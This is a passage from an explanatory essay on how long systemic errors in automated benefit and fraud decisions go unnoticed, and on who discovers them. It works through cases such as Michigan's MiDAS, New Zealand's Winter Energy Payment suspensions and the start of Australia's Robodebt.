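# How long systemic errors in automated decisions go unnoticed, and who finds them

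## What automated adjudication is and when an error in it is systemic

In automated adjudication, software decides individual claims, debts or applications, and no person judges the case before the decision takes effect. Benefit agencies use it to award and stop payments, insurers to settle claims, and lenders to accept or refuse credit. Most of these decisions are routine, and software makes them faster and more consistently than clerks did. But a mistaken line of code, or one that no longer matches the law, produces the same wrong result in every case that meets its conditions until somebody notices.

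Official definitions differ in breadth. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian federal agencies, *Automated Decision Making* (2025), uses "automated system" for any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision, including one that only recommends an outcome. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* is narrower and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, narrows the category further in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which says that a system makes no decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a list of accepted payment cards. A study of mass errors has to count such systems as automated adjudication, because a faulty preset rule can harm as many people as a faulty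 model.

### One claim from form to payment

Suppose someone loses a job and applies online for unemployment benefit. The system stores the answers and fetches other records, such as wages from the tax authority. A fault can enter even at this stage. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to agree early on what facts such as "spouse" or "income" mean in each connected system. If the tax authority's "income" includes a payment that benefit law ignores, every claimant who received that payment starts with a wrong figure.

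The system next applies its rules to the data. Programmers write these "business rules" from the legislation and the agency's policies. For example, a rule might refuse a claim if savings exceed a limit and otherwise pay a rate that depends on age and household. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call such systems hand-coded and give benefit administration as the standard example. Their other four classes are glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. The most important distinction here is whether a person wrote the decision rule or a model learned it from data. People can inspect a written rule, but its effects can still surprise those who wrote it. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses anyone continuously out of work for more than six months, which might exclude women who took maternity leave.

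Some organizations chain a rule engine and a model. *Automated Claims Adjudication*, from openIMIS, describes such a design for insurance claims. A rule engine reviews every claim and sends the invalid ones to a human reviewer. A trained model then examines the rest and flags suspicious ones for human review. The system holds back a percentage of the unsuspicious claims so that reviewers can estimate how well the model works, and it releases the others for immediate payment. A patent application on uspto.report uses the term "pend rules" for the conditions that divert a claim to manual review. Because the software in such designs also selects the cases that people see, a claim it wrongly treats as ordinary reaches a reviewer only if it falls into the held-back sample.

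At the end, the system records the outcome, sends the claimant a notice and passes the amount on for payment. The case is then over unless the claimant objects.

A person used to look at each case at some point before the decision was final. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this changed at the Dutch student grants office. Officials there once decided each application themselves. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. One head of department, after seeing a student arrive by car, decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept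 the computer's proposed decision. After a new act in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

The change had benefits, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. But discretion had moved to the people who turn statutes into code. The designers of the Dutch student finance system built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that the administrative court later rejected. An official who misread the same rules would have misapplied them only in their own cases, not in every case the system handled.

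### How much the software decides

With full automation, software makes the finding and imposes the consequence. Michigan's unemployment agency worked this way until August 2015. Its program used logic trees to identify fraud, and a claimant's failure to return a questionnaire led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency described its former practice as using a computer to identify fraud and assess penalties in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

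Elsewhere the software only flags a case, and the organization suspends payment while it investigates. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays child benefit, matched its claimants against airline data to find people who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. A match was officially only a reason to investigate, but it stopped the family's payments. The National Audit Office found in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* that HMRC dropped an early check of payroll records when it began the full rollout in August 2025, after which many more eligible claimants had their payments suspended. The minister Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC has since restored the check and no longer suspends payments at the outset.

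In a third arrangement, the software calculates or recommends and a member of staff applies the result. Whether anyone judges the case then depends on working conditions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool for benefit caseworkers, who officially have the final say. A civil-society participant in the research pointed out that caseworkers might be short of time and might have to justify any departure from Avola's recommendation in writing to quality staff, which would make it easier to agree. The ICO's draft test for meaningful involvement requires the person to have the authority and training to change the outcome, and to consider the relevant data in every case before the organization applies the decision, so occasional spot-checks fail it. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in *Case C-634/21, OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* that a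 credit agency's score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

An official's name on a decision does not show whether a person or a system made it. When an Australian statute permits automation, it normally provides that a named office-holder "is taken" to have made whatever the system decides, as the Office of Parliamentary Counsel explains in *Automated decision making* (2025). This makes the office-holder legally responsible for the decision, whether or not they saw the file.

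The well-known scandals are often discussed together, but they differ in what the software decided. The Michigan software found people guilty of fraud. The British data match selected families, and HMRC suspended their payments before questioning them. In the Australian penalty system described below, an official judged the job seeker's excuse and the software then cancelled the benefit. Any account of such a case has to state exactly what the software decided, because at that step no person was there to stop an error before it reached the claimant.

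### Scattered mistakes and systemic errors

A systemic error is a single fault in a rule, data source, program or model that makes many decisions wrong in the same way, unlike an ordinary clerical error.

Two offices each decide 10,000 claims for a benefit that depends on monthly income. In the first, clerks do the arithmetic and get 2% of the claims wrong. One clerk transposes two digits, another overlooks a child, and a third reads the wrong line of a payslip. The 200 wrong decisions have nearly 200 causes, and some favour the claimant while others don't. In the second office, a program does the arithmetic. It handles monthly wages correctly but converts weekly wages to monthly ones by multiplying by five, when a month contains on average 52/12, or about 4.33, weeks. A claimant who earns £300 a week has a monthly income of £1,300, but the program records £1,500. In this office, 200 of the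 10,000 claimants receive weekly wages, and all 200 get too little benefit.

Both offices have an error rate of 2%, so a reviewer who draws 100 files at random from either should expect about two wrong ones. In the second office, however, the error affects every weekly-paid claimant and nobody else, so a reviewer who thought to pull only weekly-paid files would see the fault at once. A second clerk who catches nine slips in ten would leave the first office with 20 wrong decisions, while running the program again would leave the second with all 200. A successful appeal corrects one decision in either office, and in the second the other 199 people with the same grievance hear nothing about it. Once someone understands the problem, repair is far easier in the second office, because changing one number stops the error for good and a search for weekly wages finds everyone the office owes money.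 The harm therefore depends heavily on how long the fault runs before someone recognizes the common cause, a period known as the detection lag.

People can cause systemic errors without software, as when clerks all follow the same mistaken instruction. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns in *Room for Improvement* that a wrong assumption about the law can spread through an agency's decisions because "that's how it's always been done". Some mass harms from automation, on the other hand, have no single fault behind them. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of the American food-assistance programme SNAP, contrasts two lawsuits. In one, an added automated data match imposed an eligibility condition that federal law did not contain, and removing the match was enough to fix the problem. In the other, against Missouri's social services department, claimants faced long waits and could not reach anyone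 for a required interview. No single rule was wrong, and it was unclear what a judge should order the department to change. Harm of the Missouri kind falls outside the definition of a systemic error because there is no single fault to discover.

### Execution errors and specification errors

An execution error occurs when the system departs from its own rules, and a specification error occurs when it follows rules that are unlawful or not what anyone intended. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated scheme that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations, has produced both kinds of error.

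Under the framework, a job seeker with repeated failures enters a "penalty zone", where further failures cost them money, and leaves it after meeting all requirements for three months. Two software defects kept some people in the zone too long, so they could incur penalties after they should have left. The defects dated from the start of the scheme on 1 July 2018 and affected 1,165 people, according to the *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). This is an execution error because the rule was clear and the program did not follow it.

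The specification error concerned the heaviest penalty, the cancellation of benefit. Until April 2022 the law provided that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate, for example where a job seeker missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that nobody changed the system. When officials recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the software still cancelled the payment automatically. DEWR counts 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. The program's output had been lawful before the amendment, which shows that a change in the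 law can create a specification error without any change to the software.

Testers find an execution error by comparing the program's output with the business rules. That comparison misses a specification error, because the program and the rules agree, so someone has to compare the rules with the statute. To make that possible, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide recommends citing the section of the act that each business rule comes from. The reviewer must also be willing to question the rule. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that delivers the payments, checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but the Ombudsman thought those checks were unlikely to catch the cancellations because the agency assumed the automation was lawful.

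Faults of specification and faults of execution are harder to tell apart in a learned model, because no one wrote down the rule that the model applies. If a model trained on past decisions reproduces an unlawful pattern in them, it is working as trained, and the fault is best treated as one of specification. The fault is one of execution if the organization connects that model to the wrong data field.

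### The direction of an error

A fault may take money from people or give them money they are not due, and which of these it does largely determines whether anyone outside the organization hears of it. Bovens and Zouridis observed that in a fully automated agency, an official becomes involved only if the citizen sends some signal, such as a complaint or a notice of objection. People who lose money have a reason to do so, while those who gain have little reason to and may not know that anything is wrong. This argument rests on incentives rather than on counts of complaints, but it is hard to see why people who gain would be more likely to complain.

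People who lose out from an error do not always complain either. British law now gives people the right to get information about a significant automated decision, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Those rights help a person who suspects a mistake, but the weekly-paid claimant in the invented office may believe the monthly income of £1,500 shown on the notice. A finding of fraud is much harder to overlook, particularly in Michigan, where the penalty was four times the alleged overpayment.

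Errors in the claimant's favour are more likely to show up in the accounts. Ross Martin's *NAO flags fraud and error at HMRC* reports that Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General has repeatedly qualified the opinion on HMRC's accounts, which means attaching a formal reservation, because of material error and fraud in child benefit, research tax reliefs and tax credits. Such totals show that money is being lost, but not whether a single fault is the cause. A fault that overpays 100 people by £50 and underpays another 100 by the same amount leaves total spending unchanged, so it does not show up in the accounts. Any list of discovered errors will probably lean towards those that took enough money from people to make them protest.

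### The discovery channels

A discovery channel is the kind of person or body that brings an error to light. Most channels depend on claimants, but a single claimant usually sees only one case, which is not enough to tell a systemic error from a clerical slip.

- Lawyers see a client's whole file beside the law that should have governed it, and those with many clients may notice a pattern, as the lawyer Gray did when fraud cases jumped around the time Michigan's new system arrived (Michigan Public (2015) carried the warning).
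- Ombudsmen, the independent officials who investigate complaints free of charge, can compare grievances from many people and so recognize what Public Finance, in *Could public sector ombudsman services prevent systemic public sector failures?*, describes as an apparently isolated "unfortunate error" that is the first symptom of something wider.
- Auditors see the money and the management of a whole programme; Britain's state auditor both audits departments' accounts and examines value for money, as the National Audit Office sets out in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).
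- Journalists see what claimants, insiders and documents show them, and can bring together strangers with the same story, as The Detail did in the reporting behind *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.
- Employees and internal reviewers can see the code, the business rules and the full run of decisions, which no outsider sees without the organization's help.

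## How to date an error and credit its discovery

To compare discovery channels fairly, a researcher needs the same kinds of dates for every case. A news report often gives only the day a scandal broke and who broke it. A clerk may have asked about the problem months earlier, and someone in another office may have already worked out the cause.

### Six dates and two lags

The history of an error has six dates, and a document should stand behind each one.

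- Onset is the date of the first wrong decision that the fault caused. Decision records are the best evidence, and a launch date is a fair substitute. The mistake itself may be older. In the invented office that multiplied weekly wages by five, the program might have run for a month before anyone with weekly wages applied, and the clock starts with that application.
- The first signal is the earliest recorded complaint, query or warning that points to the fault, whether or not anyone understood it. Complaint logs, staff emails and letters from members of parliament are the places to look.
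- Diagnosis is the date on which someone first recognized that the wrong decisions had a common cause. A memo or legal opinion may fix it. Failing that, the first count of the victims gives a latest possible date, because nobody can count a group without knowing what its members have in common.
- Acknowledgement is the date on which the organization's leaders accepted that the error was systemic. The evidence may be minutes, a briefing or an apology.
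- The stop is the date of the last wrong decision, which usually follows a software change or an instruction to staff.
- Repair is the date by which the organization has corrected its past decisions and paid what it owes.

The detection lag runs from onset to diagnosis, and the acknowledgement lag runs from diagnosis to acknowledgement. If a program first underpays someone on 1 March, an analyst traces the cause on 9 June, and the director accepts the finding on 29 June, then the detection lag is 100 days and the acknowledgement lag is 20 days. The date of the first signal helps to explain the detection lag. If a claimant complained on 5 March, the agency had a clue for 96 of the 100 days. If nobody complained until 5 June, handling complaints perfectly would have shortened the lag by only four days.

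With a specification error, staff may know exactly why every decision came out as it did and still see nothing wrong. They have diagnosed the error only once they recognize that the rule itself is wrong.

### When a date is in dispute

Where the evidence conflicts, the safest course is to keep the earliest and latest dates it allows and give the lag as a range. If the onset was between 1 and 10 March and the diagnosis was some time in June, the detection lag is 83 to 121 days. A midpoint would look more precise, but no document would support it.

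Records from the time deserve more weight than later recollections. An organization accused of failing to act on a known problem has a reason to date its own understanding late, and its opponents have a reason to date it early. The date also depends on wording, since a minister may have "received" a warning in June, "become aware" of a problem in July and "learned its full extent" in August. To date an acknowledgement, the researcher also has to say whose acceptance counts and apply the same choice to every case.

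When only the date of the diagnosis is uncertain, the total time from onset to acknowledgement is still known, but nobody can say how much of the delay came from failing to understand the error and how much from failing to tell the leaders.

### People multiplied by time

One measure of an error's harm is person-days, the total number of days that each affected person went without a payment. The lag shows only how long the error lasted, and a count of victims gives equal weight to someone who lost a payment for a week and someone who lost it for six months.

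Suppose an error deprives *r* new people of money every day, and the organization fixes it and repays them all after *T* days. By then, *rT* people have waited an average of *T*/2 days, so the total harm is *rT*²/2 person-days. At ten people a day, an error that lasts 50 days affects 500 people and causes 12,500 person-days of harm. One that lasts 100 days affects 1,000 people and causes 50,000. Doubling the duration therefore doubles the number of victims but quadruples the harm. The harm grows more slowly if some people get their money back early by complaining, and it grows only in proportion to the duration if the error affects everyone on the first day.

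Person-days count the loss of a heating supplement and the loss of a whole income alike, so the sums of money belong beside them.

### Who gets the credit

The first person to notice an error, the first to diagnose it and the one who forces the leaders to acknowledge it are often different people. A table needs a separate entry for each role, because a single "discoverer" column leaves out two of them and tends to credit whoever was most public.

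Credit for noticing goes to whoever sent the first signal, even if it was only a puzzled question. A general warning that automation is risky does not count, because it does not point to the fault. Credit for diagnosis goes to whoever first identified the common cause. If no record names that person, "unknown" is a better entry than the newspaper that published the finding. Credit for forcing acknowledgement is the hardest to assign. An apology the day after a news story suggests that the story prompted it, but the leaders may already have received an internal report. If the evidence does not show which of two pressures forced the acknowledgement, both belong in the entry.

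Many signals of an error pass through several people. When a pensioner complains to a member of parliament whose office then writes to the ministry, the pensioner noticed the problem and the office passed on the complaint. An entry that named only the office would overstate how good politicians are at spotting errors.

### New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) helps pensioners and people on benefits pay for heating. Those who qualify get the money automatically from 1 May to 1 October, according to the *Winter Energy Payment* page of Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service. In 2026 the ministry wrongly stopped this payment for thousands of pensioners and veterans.

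The error came from a law about something else, the Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Act 2025, which took effect on 2 March 2026 and requires the ministry to review people on certain payments at least once every 52 weeks. Work and Income's *Confirming your circumstances* lists those payments, which include a supplement for housing costs. StudyLink's *annual circumstances review* explained before the launch that clients get a form prefilled with the ministry's information about them, which they can complete online or on paper. If a client does not return it in time, their assistance stops. Nobody had written in an exemption for the winter heating payments of pensioners and veterans, so a pensioner who missed a form about a disability allowance, for example, also lost the winter heating payment.

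Software did at least part of this work. The bill's explanatory note said that automated decision-making would administer parts of the reviews and so free up frontline staff, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026). Staff still assessed many of the returned forms. The suspension itself was probably automatic, because Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* describes the system as suspending payments as the law required. The ministry's own statement, MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), says that assistance "is suspended" if people do not respond, but not whether a person or a program suspends it.

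This was a specification error, because the ministry had never intended the law to stop these payments. Checking a sample of suspensions against the statute would have found nothing wrong. MSD's *Addressing errors with the Winter Energy Payment legislation* (2019) records a similar earlier problem with the same payment. Parliament had to amend the law in 2019 to match the original policy in two situations.

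The main record of the dates is MSD's *Winter Energy Payments and Confirming your Circumstances*, a 25-page review that the ministry released on 10 September 2026. Janet Green, the ministry's general manager of workplace integrity, wrote it, and the independent director David Smol peer-reviewed it. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes the review at length, and Waatea News gives the same main dates.

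| Date | Winter Energy Payment error, 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 28 April | Start of the season's payments, in the review as Waatea News reports it |
| First signal | 30 April | A staff member's query, in the review as News Wire reports it |
| Diagnosis | Between 30 April and 13 August | The first query and the completion of an internal check |
| Acknowledgement | 13 August by senior leaders, 18 August by ministers | The review, and News Wire on the ministers' apology |
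| Stop | Probably August | The ministry's first count covers suspensions up to 7 August |
| Repair | By 10 September for the clients, but not for the law | MSD's statement and the review's recommendations |

The record supports 28 April as the start of the error better than 1 May, the official start of the payment and the date from which the ministry's first count ran, because a staff member was already asking about suspended payments on 30 April. The drafting mistake was ten months older, since the act received Royal assent on 27 June 2025.

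There is no published date for the diagnosis of this error. For three months staff, clients and MPs' offices asked why winter payments had stopped, and each time the ministry replied that the system was working as the law required. The review describes this answer as "technically correct". Whoever gave it evidently knew how the suspensions came about but missed that they were unintended. The people who prepared the law had assumed that pensioners' winter payments were safe. It seems that at first nobody connected what some staff knew about the law's effect with what others knew about its purpose. Somebody had made that connection by 13 August, when the ministry finished an internal check that found roughly 4,000 to 6,000 people still waiting for it to correct their payments.

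A whistleblower's account could move the diagnosis earlier. *What's going on at the MSD?* (Oliver, 2026) relays a report in The Post, a Wellington newspaper, that a ministry insider described the issue as, in the reporter's words, "bubbling away for months". That could mean staff had understood the cause for months and the ministry's main failure was in telling its leaders, or that they had only seen complaints pile up and the failure was in working out what the complaints had in common. The Waatea News headline, that the ministry "knew" within two days, overstates the evidence, because one employee's question is a first signal and not a diagnosis.

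The detection lag was therefore between 2 and 107 days. The acknowledgement lag, which ended the day senior leaders learned the full extent of the error, was between 0 and 105 days, and the two lags add up to 107 days. The detection lag was probably close to the top of its range, because Waatea News reports that the ministry treated the queries as individual cases instead of asking whether they had a common cause.

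Even 13 August is open to some doubt, because some of the senior leaders who learned the "full extent" of the problem that day may have heard of it earlier. In June the office of the opposition leader, Chris Hipkins, emailed the ministry under the subject line "Winter Energy Payment threatened to be stopped?" and copied in the minister, Louise Upston. Upston told The Post that her office had handled the email through a standard process and that she never saw it. The email counts as another signal, but its arrival in the minister's office was not an acknowledgement.

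The dates when the error stopped and was repaired are less well documented. The ministry announced in an undated notice to clients, Work and Income's *Winter Energy Payment update*, that it had restarted the payments and that people now going through a review were unaffected. It had paid the arrears by 10 September, but the legal gap remained, and the review's first recommendation was to close it. The opposition complained on 10 September, in Labour's *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026), that there was still no bill to do so.

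The ministry first counted 14,862 people. It later raised the count to 16,270 after finding two groups it had missed. One group was 588 people who had received a review form although their supplementary assistance had already stopped for another reason. The most the ministry owed any one person was $301.06.

None of these sources gives the harm in person-days, but it can be estimated roughly. If the suspensions built up evenly over the 107 days and all lasted until 13 August, 16,270 people went without payments for an average of 53.5 days, or about 870,000 person-days in total. The figure could be higher, because reviews began in March and some pensioners had probably missed a deadline before the winter payments started. It could also be lower, because most of the people in the first count apparently had their payments back before 13 August. On the same assumptions, stopping and repairing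 the error on 14 May, two weeks after the first query, would have limited the harm to about 2,400 people and 20,000 person-days.

### The backlog and its rival discoverers

A second error in the same reviews should be dated separately. The ministry had expected staff to handle about a third of the returned forms, but around 80% needed handling, and only about 46% arrived online. Forms went unprocessed past their deadlines, and people who had done everything asked of them lost money. Tom Evison, 84, handed in his documents on 21 July, a week before his deadline, and his next fortnightly payment was about $200 short. Oliver (2026), in *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’*, reports that Evison lost his disability allowance and his winter payment through separate errors, so adding together the number of people affected by each error would count him twice.

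The suspension process apparently treated an unread form like a missing one. A rule that paused suspensions while a form was in the queue would have protected people like Evison, so the backlog seems to have exposed a systemic error. If understaffing had been the only problem, the backlog would belong with the long waits in Missouri, where there was no single fault to find.

The people affected by the error were much harder to count. The reason for each suspension was in the client's file, so ministry staff read about 51,000 files one by one. They found that the error had affected 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 on supplementary assistance. The two groups overlap, and some people lost nothing because the ministry lifted the suspension before their next payment was due.

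The public broadcaster RNZ and the Green Party each have a case for saying they exposed the backlog error. Crimp (2026), in *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out*, writes that RNZ revealed it on Thursday 27 August. The Green Party claims the credit in *Greens call on Upston to front up over welfare cuts* (Menéndez March, 2026). Green MPs had already asked in Parliament whether processing delays had caused people to lose their main benefits, and the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, had replied that he was confident they had not. RNZ then published the ministry's confirmation that payments had wrongly stopped. Luxon apologised the next day and Upston four days after him, a gap that Moir (2026) criticises in *Stubborn MPs are allergic to apologies*.

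| Role | Winter Energy Payment error | Backlog error |
|---|---|---|
| First to notice | A ministry employee | Unknown |
| First to diagnose | Unknown, but by 13 August | Unknown |
| Forced acknowledgement | An internal check, perhaps after pressure from MPs' offices | RNZ, after questions from Green MPs |

The whistleblower does not belong in the first column of cases, because nothing in the account shows that they raised the alarm before the ministry's leaders knew. Luxon defended his answer to Parliament as "correct at the time", since he had learned of the backlog suspensions only on the morning of his apology. But the ministry had cleared the backlog by mid-August, before he gave that answer, so the people it harmed had already lost their payments.

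## Errors found through appeals and lawyers

In an appeal, a judge or tribunal member from outside the office that made the decision hears the claimant's side, reads the file and compares both with the law. Appeals in Michigan and Australia exposed two very large systemic errors fairly early, but both agencies continued the faulty practice for more than a year after judges told them what was wrong.

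### From one wrong decision to a pattern

An appeal can reveal a systemic error only if the claimant receives the decision, sees that it is wrong, contests it before the deadline and persists until somebody rules on it. Whoever rules on it has to explain the mistake as well as correct it. Then someone has to see enough of these rulings to notice that they all give the same explanation. Cases drop out at every step, as they did in Michigan.

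Some people did not know they had anything to contest. David Vela, an electrician, learned that the state had found him guilty of fraud when a quarter of his pay began to disappear every week. According to *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent* (Kruth, 2015), the agency had sent the notice to a wrong address two years earlier, and the time limit for an appeal was 30 days. Others received notices they couldn't answer. Tony Paris, a lawyer who sued the agency, said in Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2015) that the notices did not explain where the alleged discrepancy came from. Calling the agency was little help, since state auditors found that about 90% of calls to the unemployment line went unanswered during one period in 2014, according to the Michigan House Democrats.

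Contesting a decision also costs money. George Patterson, a millwright, had recorded every benefit payment in a ledger, but he still paid a lawyer $2,000, from money he had put aside for taxes, to fight a demand for $18,000. He won, and then received a second fraud finding for the same period of unemployment. Few people would pay a lawyer $2,000 over a missing heating supplement, so appeals are much less likely to reveal errors that take a little from each person.

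A case can also end without a ruling on the cause. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910 in December 2014. The hearings office sent the case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund the following June and cancelled its findings in September (Michigan Supreme Court, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). He got his money back, but no judge at the hearings office had explained why the agency had accused him.

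Whether anyone sees the pattern then depends on how the remaining cases are distributed among lawyers and judges. Suppose a fault produces 1,000 wrong decisions and 70 people appeal. If each person hires a different lawyer, each lawyer sees one odd case. If a specialist clinic takes 20 of the cases, its staff see the same mistake 20 times. The hearings office receives all 70 but divides them among its judges, whose job is to decide each case on its own facts.

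### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan built the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, after the 2008 recession left it owing the federal government almost $4 billion for unemployment benefits. According to Bridge Michigan, auditors had told the state's unemployment agency that its staff were too reluctant to accuse people of fraud, which might have cost between $158 million and $278 million over three years. The state hired FAST Enterprises to start building the system in 2011, and in 2013 it cut more than 500 jobs at the agency. MiDAS began issuing fraud findings without human review on 1 October 2013.

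MiDAS looked for cases in which a claimant's information did not match the employer's. A mismatch is weak evidence of fraud, and MiDAS often had only part of the file. Some records were apparently lost when the agency moved them from a 30-year-old mainframe, and documents that claimants faxed went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read. These were execution errors. The agency also made a specification error by spreading a worker's quarterly wages evenly across every week of the quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have been working while claiming.

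Judges began identifying errors in Michigan's MiDAS system in the spring of 2014. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had truthfully reported that he quit his job, and the agency's own representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed no fraud. On 29 April 2014 Judge Winston Wheaton threw out the fraud finding and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". In July another judge, Nancy Bondar, wrote that the system had been unable to read the information in a claimant's case. The Detroit Free Press obtained these decisions through a freedom of information request, and its report appears in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The agency's contractor, CSG Government Solutions, had also warned it in May 2014 that the documents behind cases transferred from the old system were often missing.

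Wheaton's decision came 210 days after the automatic findings began. It may not count as a diagnosis, because he was explaining one case and perhaps did not know about the others. The diagnosis came in April 2015 at the latest, when lawyers sued over the practice as a whole, so the detection lag was between about 7 and 19 months. Jennifer Lord, who brought a separate class action, favours the early date and says "the drumbeat was loud in April of 2014". She was suing the state at the time, which gave her a reason to say so, but the judges' written decisions support her.

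Steve Gray, a lawyer who directed a legal project for unemployed workers, noticed a jump in fraud cases around the time MiDAS arrived, though he gave no exact date for noticing it. The agency made more than 26,000 fraud findings in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Its managers could see the increase too, but they could attribute it to better fraud detection, which would have produced the same rise. The state recovered $63 million in overpayments in the first quarter it used the system, double the previous quarter's total, and a 2015 state report presented this as a success. Gray could tell false findings from better detection because he also had contact with his clients, many of whom had done nothing wrong.

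The Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal advocacy group, filed the federal lawsuit in April 2015, with the car workers' union among the plaintiffs. The backlog of all unemployment appeals peaked that month at more than 26,000. On 7 August, the agency stopped issuing fraud findings without human review. The timing suggests that the lawsuit contributed to the change, but local journalists were also reporting on the false accusations by then, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

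The state's auditors measured the problem but did not discover it, since they reported after the automatic findings had stopped. The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) dates their first report to 5 February. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), that report showed that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals. Claimants had not won all the other 92% outright, since the judges had sent some cases back to the agency and modified others. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes an April report in which the auditors said the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them and to gather more information first.

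The lawsuits went on for years. In the federal case, the state argued there was nothing left to decide because it had stopped using MiDAS to make the findings. In *Zynda et al v. Zimmer et al* (2016), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan warned that this argument faced "significant hurdles", partly because the plaintiffs were also challenging the questionnaires and notices. The parties settled in February 2017. The agreement made the 2015 reforms binding and, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced, required the agency to keep delaying collection during appeals.

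Bauserman's class action in the state courts took longer. An appeal court rejected it in 2017 for missing a deadline, but the state's supreme court revived most of it in 2019. In July 2022 the supreme court ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 of the some 40,000 people the agency had accused share the money. Gray ran the agency from June 2019 until he resigned in 2020.

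### What the 93% figure covers

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the agency reviewed 22,427 of them in 2016 and found that 20,965, or 93%, were not fraud. This error rate, the best-known fact about MiDAS, covers only the first batch the agency checked, which were cases the software had decided alone.

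The agency then reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results for all of them, and the rates are lower.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| All unappealed cases decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
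| Unappealed cases in which staff took some part | 22,589 | 44% |

If the first batch lies wholly within the 40,195 cases in the second row, the agency reversed about 74% of the remainder. The first batch therefore probably had a higher error rate than the rest, and applying its rate to all 53,633 cases would overstate the number of false accusations. Even so, the last two rows imply about 44,000 reversals.

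A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed may still have been paid incorrectly. The agency maintained that in most of the reversals, people had received money they were not due but had not meant to cheat. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but an overpayment without intent to cheat is not fraud, and the 93% measures only false accusations of fraud.

The 44% in the last row is a poor result for human oversight. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains much of it. Of the first 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled, 72% came from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. An investigator who accepted the averaged wages as evidence could review every file carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

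Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total, went through appeals. Even if all of them succeeded, appeals corrected at most about a tenth of the false findings. Those cases were still more than enough to reveal the fault, because an error rate this high would show up in a handful of files.

### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015 and moved online in September 2016. Before Robodebt, officials at Centrelink, the government's welfare payment service, compared people's reported earnings with tax records and examined the most suspicious cases by hand, often asking the employer for details. Under Robodebt, software compared the two figures and asked the person to explain any difference. If the person did not reply, or the explanation was judged inadequate, the department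 treated the difference as proof of a debt and usually added a 10% fee. Kyrou (2024) says in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the whole process usually took place without human involvement.

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights. This averaging can make an honest claimant appear to owe money, as an example with invented rates shows.

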